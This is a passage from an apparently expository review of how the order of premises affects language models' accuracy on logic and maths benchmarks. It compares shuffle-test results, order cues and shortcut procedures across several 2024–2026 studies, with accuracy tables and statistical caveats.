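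In *DecompSR*, McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested whether examples could make a model depend on a regular order. Their stories describe the positions of points on a grid, one link at a time, and the model has to give the direction from one point to another. They gave GPT-4o five examples with the links in order and then tested it on shuffled stories. Its accuracy was lower than on ordered stories, but the results were similar without examples, so the ordered examples can't account for the whole difference.

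The model's original training data may also have included the benchmark or other output from its generator. Published datasets often end up in training data, and the evaluator may have no way to check.

Finally, the model may already have a bias toward one premise order that happens to match the cue. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) studies inferences from one general and one specific premise, such as "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird". On the simplest of these, models typically did better with the specific premise first when the prompt had no examples, but often did better with the general premise first when it did. On another type of inference, Code Llama 13B's score rose from 0% to about 80% when the specific premise came first, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell. Models can therefore have order preferences that they didn't learn from a benchmark, but these preferences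 differ between models and can reverse when the prompt changes.

A weak bias would barely change a model's score in a shuffle test. Suppose a model that cannot solve the toy items answers True 60% of the time when the concluding rule comes last and 50% of the time otherwise. It scores 52.5% on the original items and 50% after shuffling. If the bias runs the other way, it scores 47.5% on the original items, and shuffling raises its score to 50%. Accuracy changes by only 2.5 points in either case, even though a trained classifier can use the same cue to score 75%.

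Strong models gain little from the order cue. A model that solves every item scores 100% in any order, even if the generator's ordering contains a strong cue. A stable score from an untrained model is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark has no order cue, though it does indicate that this model's score did not depend much on one.

Generator code can provide better evidence. For instance, Jiang and Zhai shuffle both the premises and the list of names independently of the underlying chain, and balance the direction of the question against the correct answer. The order of the premises can therefore favour an answer only by chance.

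### A regular order and the procedures it allows

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained models on arithmetic problems with a fixed or varied premise order. Each premise defines a letter by an addition or subtraction, and every premise after the first in the calculation uses the previous result. For example, a model might be given "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b" and asked for c. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so there are 23 possible answers. The model must answer without writing out any steps.

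They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 (an OpenAI language model from 2019) from scratch on problems of one to five steps. In one experiment, all premises were in forward order. In the other, the training set contained up to five orders of each problem template.

| Steps in the problem | Forward training, forward test | Varied training, forward test | Varied training, reverse test | Varied training, random test |
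|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 87% | 81% | 83% |
| 4 | 100% | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| 5 | 100% | 43% | 38% | 37% |
| 6 | 99% | 23% | 19% | 23% |

The forward-order model even solved nearly 90% of seven-step problems, two steps longer than any in its training data. Forward order removes part of the task, because the value the model needs always comes from the step before and it never has to find where a letter was defined. This is not an order cue, though, since forward order gives no clue to which of the 23 answers is right.

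Lin and colleagues checked this by restricting how far back the model could look. Each step took up six tokens, the units in which a model reads text. When each token could draw only on itself and the five before it, the model could no longer solve the problems. Accuracy recovered rapidly once each token could also draw on part of the previous step. Replacing the model's internal values at different points also indicated that it calculated each intermediate result and passed it on. The model was doing the calculation, but with a procedure suited to one premise order.

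A procedure that takes its input from the previous step should fail on most shuffled problems, but the paper does not report how the forward-order model scored on them.

The model trained on varied orders learned a different shortcut. In the example above, it could reach the right answer by adding up the numbers with their signs: 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This works in any order, but fails if the second premise is "b = 3 − a", because the minus sign then applies to the whole earlier result. The correct answer becomes 4 + 3 − (6 + 2) = −1, or 22 modulo 23.

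On five-step problems in random order, the model scored 90% when no letter followed a minus sign, 9% when one did, and 2% when four did. Yet its overall accuracy differed by only six points between forward and random order, and by one point between reverse and random. An evaluator who looked only at the shuffle test could easily miss that the model was not following the steps, because its accuracy would seem fairly stable.

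Lin and colleagues conclude that models fail to learn this kind of step-by-step reasoning unless the premise order is fixed, but their own larger experiments suggest that this is too strong. When they started from a bigger, pre-trained GPT-2 and used 500,000 five-step templates, accuracy in random order rose to 81% with three letters after minus signs and 44% with four, compared with about 4% for guessing. Varying the order made the task much harder to learn, but more training helped.

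### Some orders are harder without any pattern in the data

A model can also do worse on some premise orders when the problems have no fixed arrangement. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, to follow chains of linked numbers. Given the links 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→5 in some order, the model had to start at 1 and report the number it reached after four steps.

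The three-layer model scored 46.1% overall on four-step problems. Its accuracy was about 90% when the third link came after both the second and the fourth, and about 20% otherwise. This difference matched a prediction based on how information can travel through three layers, so it could arise without any connection between premise order and the answer.

One third of all possible orders meet the condition for the easier group. Forward order does not, because the fourth link comes after the third, and neither does reverse order. If a benchmark presented these problems in forward order, shuffling the premises would probably raise this model's accuracy. Whether shuffling raises or lowers accuracy therefore depends on the model's procedure as well as on the order a human reader would find natural.

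### Fine-tuned models on problems of at most three steps

It is often hard to tell which situation applies to a real result. In *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on short logic problems that need at most three steps of inference, then rearranged the premises. Each premise is either a single statement, such as "Alice is not timid", or two such statements joined by "or". The model has to decide whether another single statement follows from the premises.

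The training set had 100,000 problems, split equally among depths of zero to three steps and, at each depth, between the two labels. The three test sets had 1,000 problems each. One came from the same generator as the training data. The other two used the sampling methods that Zhang and colleagues developed for SimpleLogic, limited to rules with one condition, and put all the single statements at the end.

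Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored about 99% on all three after fine-tuning. Changes that left the logic intact reduced its accuracy:

| Test set | Unchanged | Premises shuffled | Single statements first | Ten duplicate premises added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same generator as training | 99.1% | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Facts and rules drawn first | 99.0% | 94.1% | 89.5% | 93.2% |
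| Labels assigned first | 99.1% | 94.1% | 89.4% | 94.9% |

On the first test set, shuffling reduced the number of correct answers by a net eight out of 1,000, which may be due to chance. The drops of about five points on the other two sets are harder to attribute to chance, and putting the single statements first roughly doubled those drops.

The training order was not entirely random because the generator added premises one at a time and discarded any that contradicted earlier ones. Ariyani and colleagues found that this check biased the positions of the single statements. A single statement is easier to contradict than an "or" statement, so the generator probably rejected more single statements as the list grew, leaving relatively more near the beginning.

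That bias does not easily explain the results, because the model did worst with single statements at the beginning. The model may have learned a procedure suited to some other feature of the training order, or that arrangement may be harder for it. The experiment does not test whether position predicted the label, so an order cue is also possible.

Ariyani and colleagues then trained a new model on equal numbers of problems in four arrangements: unchanged, shuffled, single statements first and single statements last. Both labels had the same mix of arrangements, so the arrangement could not predict the answer. The differences between arrangements shrank, which suggests that the original training data had contributed to them. But on three-step problems from the test set that assigned labels first, the new model did worse than the old one.

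The duplicates do not change what the premises entail. The experiment put them at the end of the list, where they could have separated the single statements from the question. But moving all the single statements back to the end only raised accuracy with ten duplicates from 93.2% to 93.4% on the test set that drew facts and rules first. The repetition itself seems to have lowered the model's accuracy. An ordinary shuffle test would not detect this weakness, because shuffling a list does not add or remove duplicates.

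## How far accuracy moves when premises are shuffled

The measured effect of shuffling premises ranges from almost no change in accuracy to a drop of more than 30 points, and shuffling raises accuracy on some tasks. The best-known measurements were made in 2024 on models that have since been replaced.

### If-then proofs in 2024

Chen, Chi and colleagues adapted their problems from SimpleLogic. Each problem lists if-then rules made of invented words ("If fum, then wozz"), then some facts about Alice, and asks for a proof of another fact about her. Each proof needs 4 to 12 rules, and the problem also includes 0, 5 or 10 distracting rules. There are 200 problems for each of the nine proof lengths, and each problem appears in five orders and at three distractor levels, for a total of 27,000 variants. Only the order of the rules changes, and the facts always come after them.

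Four models took the test without worked examples. At 12 rules and no distractors, they produced a valid proof this often:

| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward (τ = 1) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% |
| τ = 0.5 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| τ = 0 | 82.0% | 65.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| τ = −0.5 | 84.5% | 59.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
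| Backward (τ = −1) | 84.0% | 57.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best in forward order, but the other orders affected them differently. PaLM 2-L's accuracy fell steadily as the rules moved away from forward order, dropping 30.5 points in backward order. GPT-4-turbo lost between 12 and 20.5 points and did worst at τ = 0.5, the shuffled order closest to forward. The gap between its best and worst altered orders is 17 problems out of 200, so their exact ranking is uncertain.

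Premise order cannot leak the label here, since every label is True and only a valid proof earns credit. But forward order does reveal the sequence of proof steps, because it lists the rules in the order the proof needs them.

The strict marking also affects the size of the drop. In backward order, GPT-4-turbo never answered that the conclusion did not follow, and all its failures were proofs with invented facts or rules. A benchmark that checks only the label might have counted most of those answers as correct and shown almost no drop.

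Shuffling the premises barely affects GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on short proofs but lowers it more as the number of rules grows. With four rules, the model scored 99.0% in forward order and averaged 98.8% over the three intermediate orders. With eight rules the figures were 99.0% and 93.5%, and with twelve they were 96.5% and 80.8%. Weaker models lost accuracy with fewer rules. Shuffling lowered Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy from 65.5% to 22.5% with seven rules, and with twelve the model scored only 16.5% even in forward order.

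Distractors complicate the comparison because they lower the forward score too. The table compares forward order with the average of the three intermediate orders, again at 12 rules:

| Distractors | GPT-4-turbo | Share of forward score lost | PaLM 2-L | Share of forward score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% → 80.8% | 16% | 88.0% → 66.5% | 24% |
| 5 | 80.5% → 57.2% | 29% | 64.0% → 38.2% | 40% |
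| 10 | 57.5% → 40.0% | 30% | 36.5% → 18.2% | 50% |

Both models' accuracy fell by the most percentage points with five distractors. As a share of forward-order accuracy, the drop kept growing as the number of distractors increased, though GPT-4-turbo's barely grew beyond five.

Chen, Chi and colleagues also checked whether the models were overlooking rules in the middle of the text. They gave PaLM 2-L problems with ten distractors and put all the needed rules at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. At 12 rules, accuracy across the three positions stayed between 35.0% and 36.5% when the needed rules were in forward order, and between 16.0% and 17.0% when they were in backward order. The order of the needed rules therefore affected accuracy much more than their position in the problem did.

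### Maths problems reordered to cause failures

R-GSM, the second dataset in the same study, consists of 220 pairs of grade-school word problems. The originals come from GSM8K, a popular maths benchmark, and have at least five sentences. The last sentence stays where it is and the others move. The published percentages also make it possible to work out how many problems each model lost and gained:

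| Model | Original | Reordered | Solved only in the original | Solved only when reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 52 | 18 |

These drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary shuffle, because the annotators who rewrote the problems first searched for orders that make a model fail.

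Such a search can inflate the measured drop in accuracy. For example, a five-sentence problem with its last sentence fixed has 23 alternative orders. If a model failed each one independently 5% of the time, a random reordering would lower accuracy by 5 points, but a search through all 23 would find a failure for 69% of the problems. The real inflation must be smaller, since many orders change the answer and the annotators could not use them.

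McNemar's test gives a highly significant result for GPT-4-turbo (*z* = 20/√22, or about 4.3), but it does not correct for choosing the orders by looking at the answers. R-GSM is good evidence that harmful orders exist, even for problems of five to eight sentences, but weak evidence of how common they are.

### Proof order and exam puzzles in 2025

The effect was smaller on ProverQA, a benchmark introduced in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025). For each problem, a language model writes a short background story, a theorem prover builds the logic, and the language model puts that logic into words that fit the story. Each of the 1,500 problems has one of three labels, and the problems are split equally into easy (one or two steps), medium (three to five) and hard (six to nine).

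The published premises are already shuffled and include distractors, so Qi and colleagues ran the test in the opposite direction. They removed the distractors and then put the remaining premises in proof order. GPT-4o, working step by step after two examples, scored as follows:

| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors, shuffled (as published) | 94.2% | 79.4% | 50.0% |
| No distractors, shuffled | 94.4% | 82.2% | 57.4% |
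| No distractors, proof order | 95.6% | 87.4% | 62.4% |

Putting the premises in proof order raised accuracy by 1.2 points on easy problems and by about 5 points on the others. On hard problems, removing the distractors raised accuracy more than ordering the premises did.

The 5-point difference on hard problems is a net 25 out of 500. It is impossible to tell whether this is more than noise without knowing how many problems flipped between right and wrong, because the difference is significant under McNemar's test only if 162 or fewer did. Medium problems show a similar gain, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The labels vary here, unlike in the 2024 proofs, so an order cue in the proof-order version could in principle explain some of the gain.

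In *RiddleBench*, Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025) took 1,737 puzzles from mock examinations for Indian government jobs and shuffled the sentences that state the constraints. They report that the accuracy of QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, fell from 17.7% to 14.0% on seating arrangement puzzles and from 42.5% to 35.8% on family relationship puzzles.

The numbers are rather small to support Halder and colleagues' conclusion that QwQ relies on brittle, sequential heuristics. Family relationships make up 8% of the benchmark, or roughly 140 puzzles, so a loss of 6.7 points is about ten puzzles. That loss would be statistically significant only if about 26 or fewer answers had changed between right and wrong, in either direction. QwQ sampled its answers, so that many could easily have changed without any reordering.

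The same caution applies to another of their experiments, in which adding one irrelevant sentence to the family puzzles raised accuracy by 2.7 points, or four puzzles. They suggest the added sentence may have disrupted a bad heuristic.

### When shuffling raises the score

In some tasks the original order is, or at least looks, harder than a shuffled one. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) presents puzzles in which one witness makes a claim, such as that the train is late, and each of the others says that some witness is lying. A witness counts as believable unless a believable witness accuses them, and the model must say whether to believe the original claim.

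One study generated 2,540 puzzles in which several chains of accusations can lead back to the first witness, and then shuffled the testimonies. Raw accuracy rose for all six models compared. GPT-4o went from 51.8% to 75.4%, and even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the six, gained 2.9 percentage points.

But only 8.85% of the puzzles have the answer "yes", so a model that always answered "no" would score about 91%, more than any of the six models scored in either order. Steging and colleagues therefore prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely a model's answers correlate with the correct ones. On their scale, it is 100 for perfect answers and 0 for answers unrelated to the correct ones. By MCC, GPT-4o improved and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got much worse.

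Counts worked out from the published scores show what happened:

| | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, shuffled | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 225 "yes" puzzles | 213 | 172 | 177 | 79 |
| Correct on the 2,315 "no" puzzles | 1,101 | 1,739 | 2,028 | 2,200 |
| Accuracy | 51.8% | 75.4% | 86.8% | 89.7% |
| MCC | 24.2 | 32.4 | 48.7 | 32.3 |

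(The paper's table for the original order seems to have its precision and recall headings swapped. The counts above are the ones that reproduce its accuracy figures.)

Both models answered "yes" less often after shuffling. GPT-4o's "yes" answers fell from about 1,425, which was far too many, to about 740. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost more than half of its correct "yes" answers, but its accuracy still rose because so few puzzles have that answer. If both answers carried equal weight, accuracy would rise by about 5 points for GPT-4o and fall by about 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

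Steging and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's improvement to its tendency to process the text from the top and accept the first testimony. In the original order, that testimony is always the claim the question asks about. Its position doesn't reveal the answer, since it comes first whether the answer is "yes" or "no", but it does bias the model toward "yes". This lowers accuracy on a dataset where the answer is nearly always "no", and would have inflated accuracy on one with the opposite balance.

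*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested 28 models on inferences from two premises, with 20 ordinary examples of each type, and then repeated the test with the premises swapped. For inferences such as "Adults have driving licences; Mary has no driving licence; so Mary is not an adult", GPT-4o and Mistral 7B did better when the specific premise, here the one about Mary, came first. GPT-4 Turbo did worse, and the accuracy of one version fell below 50%.

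For the three types of inference in this order test, the expected answer is always "yes", so accuracy is the share of "yes" answers. The swap therefore moved Code Llama 13B from always answering "no" to usually answering "yes", which raised its accuracy from 0% to about 80%. This does not show that the model reasoned better, because the test has no matching invalid inferences for which "yes" would be wrong.

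Random order can also help in satisfiability problems, where the task is to decide whether a set of statements can all be true together. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* tests four models on statements in the order each generator produced them and in random order. Order made a statistically significant difference for every generator (*p* = 0.035 for one and below 0.003 for the rest). Shuffling helped for one generator. The proposed explanation is that neighbouring statements formed chains that led the models into an early wrong guess, and shuffling broke up those chains.

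### Reshuffling premises that were already random

Jiang and Zhai's 2026 study has the most detailed recent measurements. It uses puzzles about lines of 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 puzzles at each of nine sizes. The premises give the order of each pair of neighbours, and the question is whether the person at one end stands in front of the person at the other.

In their separate tests of order and wording, rewording turns "Amy is in front of Bob" into "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the latter at its minimal reasoning setting, answered only yes or no:

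| Version | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Original prompt, sent again | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| New order only | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Half the premises reworded, same order | 90.3% | 84.8% |
| All premises reworded, same order | 84.1% | 82.4% |
| All premises reworded, new order | 84.1% | 82.9% |

Shuffling the premises alone changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points, even compared with the better of the two runs of the original prompt. When every premise was reworded but the original order was kept, GPT-4.1 scored 9.1 points lower than with shuffling alone, and GPT-5 scored 11.2 points lower. When the premises were both reworded and shuffled, the gaps were 9.1 and 10.7 points, so shuffling did not add to the loss from rewording.

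Individual answers were less stable than the averages. Across the GPT models, answers matched 2.3 to 7.9 points less often when the premises were reshuffled than when the identical prompt was repeated. Order had some effect on these models, but the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out.

Premise order may still matter even though accuracy changed little. The original premises were already in random order, so shuffling them did not take away a forward order that could have helped the models. The puzzles also have a shortcut, which Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cho and Dev stand in that order, and the question is whether Ana is in front of Dev. Only one premise mentions Ana, "Ana is in front of Ben". Since every question is about the two ends of the line, that premise is enough to show that Ana is at the front, and the model can ignore the others.

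The shortcut works wherever the premise appears. A cruder version, which only checks whether the person comes first in that sentence, also works in any premise order but fails when the sentence is reworded as "Ben is behind Ana". Rewording lowered accuracy far more than reordering did, as would be expected if models used something like this cruder version.

Other changes in wording had even larger effects. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" in the same puzzles, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of those prompts, although "yes" was correct for only half of them.

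### Flips behind nearly equal scores

GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original puzzles and 72.0% on a version with the premises reordered and reworded. The scores differ by only two points, but 278 of the 1,800 puzzles went from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right. The net gain of 36 puzzles gives *z* = 36/√592, or about 1.5.

Premise order doesn't explain all 592 flips, because this comparison also changes the wording and GPT-5-mini is inconsistent even when nothing changes. It gave the same answer 75.1% of the time when given the identical prompt twice, and 67.1% of the time across the two versions. Most of the instability was therefore already there, and the new presentation added about eight percentage points.

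The measured effect of rewriting a puzzle can be larger in a more consistent model. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers on puzzles using relations other than front and behind. Its accuracy on the original front-and-behind puzzles rose from 55.6% to 81.2%, and agreement between its answers to identical prompts rose from 64.8% to 93.7%. Agreement between its answers to the original and rewritten versions rose less, from 57.3% to 73.3%, so the gap between the two kinds of agreement grew from 7.5 to 20.4 points.

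Their faulty early generator listed the names in standing order, and its results suggest how large the effect can be when order reveals the answer. A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on those puzzles scored 100.0% with the ordered list and 62.3% with a shuffled one. Qwen3.5-27B, which was not trained on them, scored 90.5% and 77.3%. This 13-point drop shows that a model can pick up this kind of cue without having learned it from the benchmark.

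### Reasoning before answering

The results above for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini come from models that answered almost immediately. Jiang and Zhai also ran GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. The rewritten version again combines a new order with rewording:

| Reasoning effort | Up to 1,024 people, original | Up to 1,024, rewritten | 2,048 people, original | 2,048, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
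| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

In puzzles with up to 1,024 people, even a little reasoning almost closed the accuracy gap between the original and rewritten versions. The rewritten puzzles still took more reasoning, which accuracy alone doesn't show. At high effort, GPT-5.4 used an average of 3,455 reasoning tokens on them and 2,052 on the originals.

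The gap returned at 2,048 people and reached 29 points at high effort. Length may not be the only cause, because the rewording method also changed. In the smaller puzzles, the reworded premises all described one stretch at the back of the line. In the largest puzzles, each premise had a 50% chance of being reworded, so the two phrasings were mixed unpredictably along the whole line. The 29-point gap also cannot be attributed to premise order, because these runs did not include a version that changed only the order.

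Token limits can also lower accuracy when a model needs more tokens to solve the rewritten puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B was tested with its reasoning mode on and a limit of 24,000 tokens. Among the puzzles it finished, it got 100.0% of the originals and 99.6% of the rewritten ones right. When unfinished answers counted as wrong, its scores were 87.0% and 79.1%, so nearly all of the eight-point difference came from answers that reached the token limit. QwQ's losses on RiddleBench may have a similar cause, since it had a limit of 8,192 tokens.

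### The measured changes side by side

The table gives accuracy before and after reordering. For ProverQA, "before" means proof order, although the published version is the shuffled one.

| Task | Model | Kind of reordering | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then proofs, 4 rules | GPT-4-turbo | Forward to shuffled | 99.0% → 98.8% | −0.2 |
| If-then proofs, 12 rules | GPT-4-turbo | Forward to shuffled | 96.5% → 80.8% | −15.7 |
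| If-then proofs, 12 rules | PaLM 2-L | Forward to backward | 88.0% → 57.5% | −30.5 |
| R-GSM | GPT-4-turbo | Original to orders found by searching for failures | 94.1% → 85.0% | −9.1 |
| ProverQA, hard | GPT-4o | Proof order to shuffled | 62.4% → 57.4% | −5.0 |
| RiddleBench, seating | QwQ 32B | Published to shuffled | 17.7% → 14.0% | −3.7 |
| RiddleBench, family | QwQ 32B | Published to shuffled | 42.5% → 35.8% | −6.7 |
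| Witness puzzles | GPT-4o | Claim first to shuffled | 51.8% → 75.4% | +23.6 |
| Witness puzzles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claim first to shuffled | 86.8% → 89.7% | +2.9 |
| Default reasoning, one type | Code Llama 13B | Two premises swapped | 0% → about 80% | about +80 |
| People in a line | GPT-4.1 | Random to random | 93.1% → 93.2% | +0.1 |
| People in a line | GPT-5 | Random to random | 94.1% → 93.6% | −0.5 |
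| JustLogic | Two models | Published to shuffled | | +2.8 and −3.3 |

Much of the variation in how far accuracy moves comes from the starting order. Accuracy falls most when a long proof starts in forward order, and changes least when one random order replaces another. The change also depends on how hard the proof is for the model. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy barely fell on four-rule proofs, which it could solve in any order. Gemini 1.0 Pro rarely solved twelve-rule proofs at all, so its accuracy on them could fall only slightly.

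The large gains, by contrast, occur where one correct answer is much more common than the other, or where every question has the same correct answer. In these cases, a shift toward "yes" or "no" can change accuracy substantially even if the quality of the reasoning stays the same.

The losses in the table fall from 15 to 30 points in 2024 to almost none in 2026, but the task and the starting order changed along with the models, so the table does not show whether newer models handle shuffled premises better. GPT-5.4's results suggest that reasoning before answering helps a great deal, but its puzzles also started in random order and allowed the endpoint shortcut. A fair comparison would test newer models on the twelve-rule proofs from 2024, in the same five orders and with the same strict marking.

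## Why order affects models without leaking the label, and what reduces the effect

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested models on proofs whose labels were all True, so the premise order could not reveal the answer. Accuracy still fell when the rules were not in forward order. Their explanation is that a model tends to apply rules in the order the prompt lists them, which works until it reaches a rule whose condition it has not yet established.

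### Following the list

Suppose Alice is A, and the prompt asks whether she is E. The proof needs four rules:

1. If A then B.
2. If B then C.
3. If C then D.
4. If D then E.

In this order, a model can apply each rule as it reads it. If the prompt lists the rules as 2, 1, 4, 3 instead, the first rule listed needs B, which the model has not yet proved. The model can still reach a valid proof if it skips that rule and returns to it later. It could also write "Alice is B" as if the prompt had stated it, or answer that no proof exists, but neither gives a valid proof.

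Skipping takes more work in some orders than in others. A model that repeatedly goes down the list from the top, applying every rule it can, needs three passes for the order 2, 1, 4, 3. For a simple chain like this one, the number of passes is one plus the number of pairs of consecutive rules (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on) that appear in reverse order. A chain of twelve rules takes one pass in forward order, an average of 6.5 in random order and twelve in backward order.

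If the explanation is right, most of the extra errors should be invented facts and wrong claims that no proof exists. Chen, Chi and colleagues sorted the failed proofs for problems with 12 rules and no distractors. Each cell gives the share of all problems in forward order, at τ = 0 and in backward order:

| Model | Wrongly denied a proof | Invented a rule | Invented a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.5% → 4.5% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 3.5% → 3.5% | 1.5% → 10.0% → 12.5% |
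| PaLM 2-L | 0.5% → 2.0% → 1.0% | 3.0% → 11.0% → 11.5% | 8.5% → 21.5% → 30.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.5% → 55.0% → 34.5% | 9.5% → 7.5% → 14.5% | 35.5% → 34.5% → 47.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 28.0% → 34.0% → 27.5% | 5.0% → 9.0% → 11.5% | 50.5% → 57.0% → 60.5% |

The two expected errors, inventing facts and wrongly claiming that no proof exists, account for 12.5 of the 14.5 points that GPT-4-turbo lost between forward order and τ = 0. For PaLM 2-L, they account for 14.5 of the 22.5 points lost, and invented rules account for the other 8. GPT-3.5-turbo did not invent more facts at τ = 0 than in forward order, but it was more than twice as likely to claim wrongly that no proof existed.

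An invented rule can be a fairly small mistake. In one published example, GPT-3.5-turbo had proved that Alice was "jite" and needed the rule "If jite, then chade", but it wrote "If chefe, then chade". The conclusion was correct, but the strict marking counts the proof as a failure.

The table fits the explanation well for the two stronger models. A more direct test would be whether the invented facts were the missing conditions of the next rule in the list, but the table does not show this.

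The evidence from the reordered maths problems is weaker. In one problem, the number of gerbils depends on the number of fish, which the reordered version gives later, and GPT-3.5-turbo instead used the number of rabbits it had just calculated. Chen, Chi and colleagues attribute 15% of GPT-4-turbo's new failures to quantities still unknown at that point in the text, and 45% to ignoring the order of events. For the other three models, the two categories together account for only 39% to 48% of new failures.

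The remaining failures vary. One problem mentions yellow cars and later says that "they" have three times as many blue cars as green ones. When those sentences were reordered, GPT-4-turbo applied "three times" to the yellow cars and answered 53 instead of 23. This looks more like a misreading than a missing intermediate result.

The explanation does not cover a logic example from He and colleagues. The model has to conclude that some orchestra premiered a music piece from three premises: the Vienna Music Society is an orchestra, it premiered Symphony No. 9, and that symphony is a music piece. None of these premises depends on another, so their order should not matter. After shuffling, the model answered that the premises do not specify which orchestras premiered music pieces. The premise about the premiere was fourth in the list both before and after shuffling.

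### Distance and position

Another possible explanation is that shuffling moves the needed rules to places where models tend to overlook them, such as the middle of a long text. The position control described earlier makes this unlikely for PaLM 2-L, whose accuracy hardly changed when the needed rules moved as a block. The longest prompts had only about 300 tokens, so the result may not apply to long documents.

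The distance between needed rules also seems to matter little. The control kept these rules together, while the main experiment scattered distractors among them. With eight needed rules and ten distractors, PaLM 2-L's forward-order score was 67% to 68% in the control and 68.5% in the main experiment. Its backward-order score was 39% to 40% in the control and 39.5% in the main experiment.

### Why backward order can be easier than random order

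Repeated passes from the top of the list would make backward order the hardest. PaLM 2-L fits this pattern, but GPT-4-turbo does not. The table compares backward order with the average of the three intermediate orders, for proofs with 12 rules:

| Distractors | GPT-4-turbo, intermediate | GPT-4-turbo, backward | PaLM 2-L, intermediate | PaLM 2-L, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.8% | 84.0% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
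| 5 | 57.2% | 72.5% | 38.2% | 32.5% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 46.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% |

With ten rules and no distractors, GPT-4-turbo scored 99.0%, 91.0%, 82.5%, 88.5% and 92.5% as the rule order went from forward to backward. It scored lowest on the most disordered list, which was midway between the two.

Chen, Chi and colleagues suggest that backward order allows backward chaining, in which the model starts from the query. To prove E, it uses the first rule in the list, "If D then E", which requires D. The next rule, "If C then D", provides D but requires C, and so on down to the facts.

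The model could also use a simpler procedure, starting from the facts and going up the list, because in backward order the next rule it needs is always the one above. Both procedures take a single pass and would give similar accuracy. The order of the steps in the written proofs could show which one the model used, but the study does not report that order.

The errors are consistent with either procedure. With premises in backward order, GPT-4-turbo never said that no proof existed, as if it could always find one, but it invented more facts than in any other order. A model would make this kind of error if it read "If D then E" first and wrote down D without proving it.

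### People also prefer some orders

Psychologists found order effects in people well before anyone tested language models. Chen, Chi and colleagues cite two studies. In one of them, *The Effect of Premise Order in Conditional Reasoning*, Girotto, Mazzocco and Tasso (1997) compared two kinds of inference from a rule "If P then Q". When people were told P and could infer Q, order had no significant effect. The inference was harder when they were told that Q was false and had to infer that P was false, and they did better on it if "not Q" came before the rule.

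*Preferred Premise Order in Propositional Reasoning* (Dekeyser et al., 2000) found that people prefer an order in which they can draw a conclusion from each premise as soon as they read it. Forward order allows this, and all four models did best with it.

Chen, Chi and colleagues conclude that order affects models much more than it affects people. The comparison is loose because Girotto and colleagues changed whether a fact came before or after a single rule, while the model experiments rearranged up to 12 rules and left the facts at the end. Nobody gave the 12-rule proofs to people. They might also do badly if they had to read a shuffled list once and write the proof without notes.

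### How order enters the model

In each layer of a language model, an operation called attention lets each token draw on information from others. Attention alone does not depend on token order, so models add a positional encoding that marks each token's position. Most language models also have a causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) cite a proof that a model can reconstruct the order from the mask alone.

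The mask also means that if a rule comes before the fact it needs, the model processes the rule's tokens without access to that fact. It can combine the two only at a later token, for instance while writing the proof.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with small problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (not A or not B). C is", where the model must answer True or False immediately. The paper presents each problem in two orders, with the facts first and with the expression first. When the expression comes first, the model's internal values at the end of the expression are the same whether B is true or false, because the model has not yet read the facts.

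This constraint applies equally to all four models in the study, but the effect on accuracy varied:

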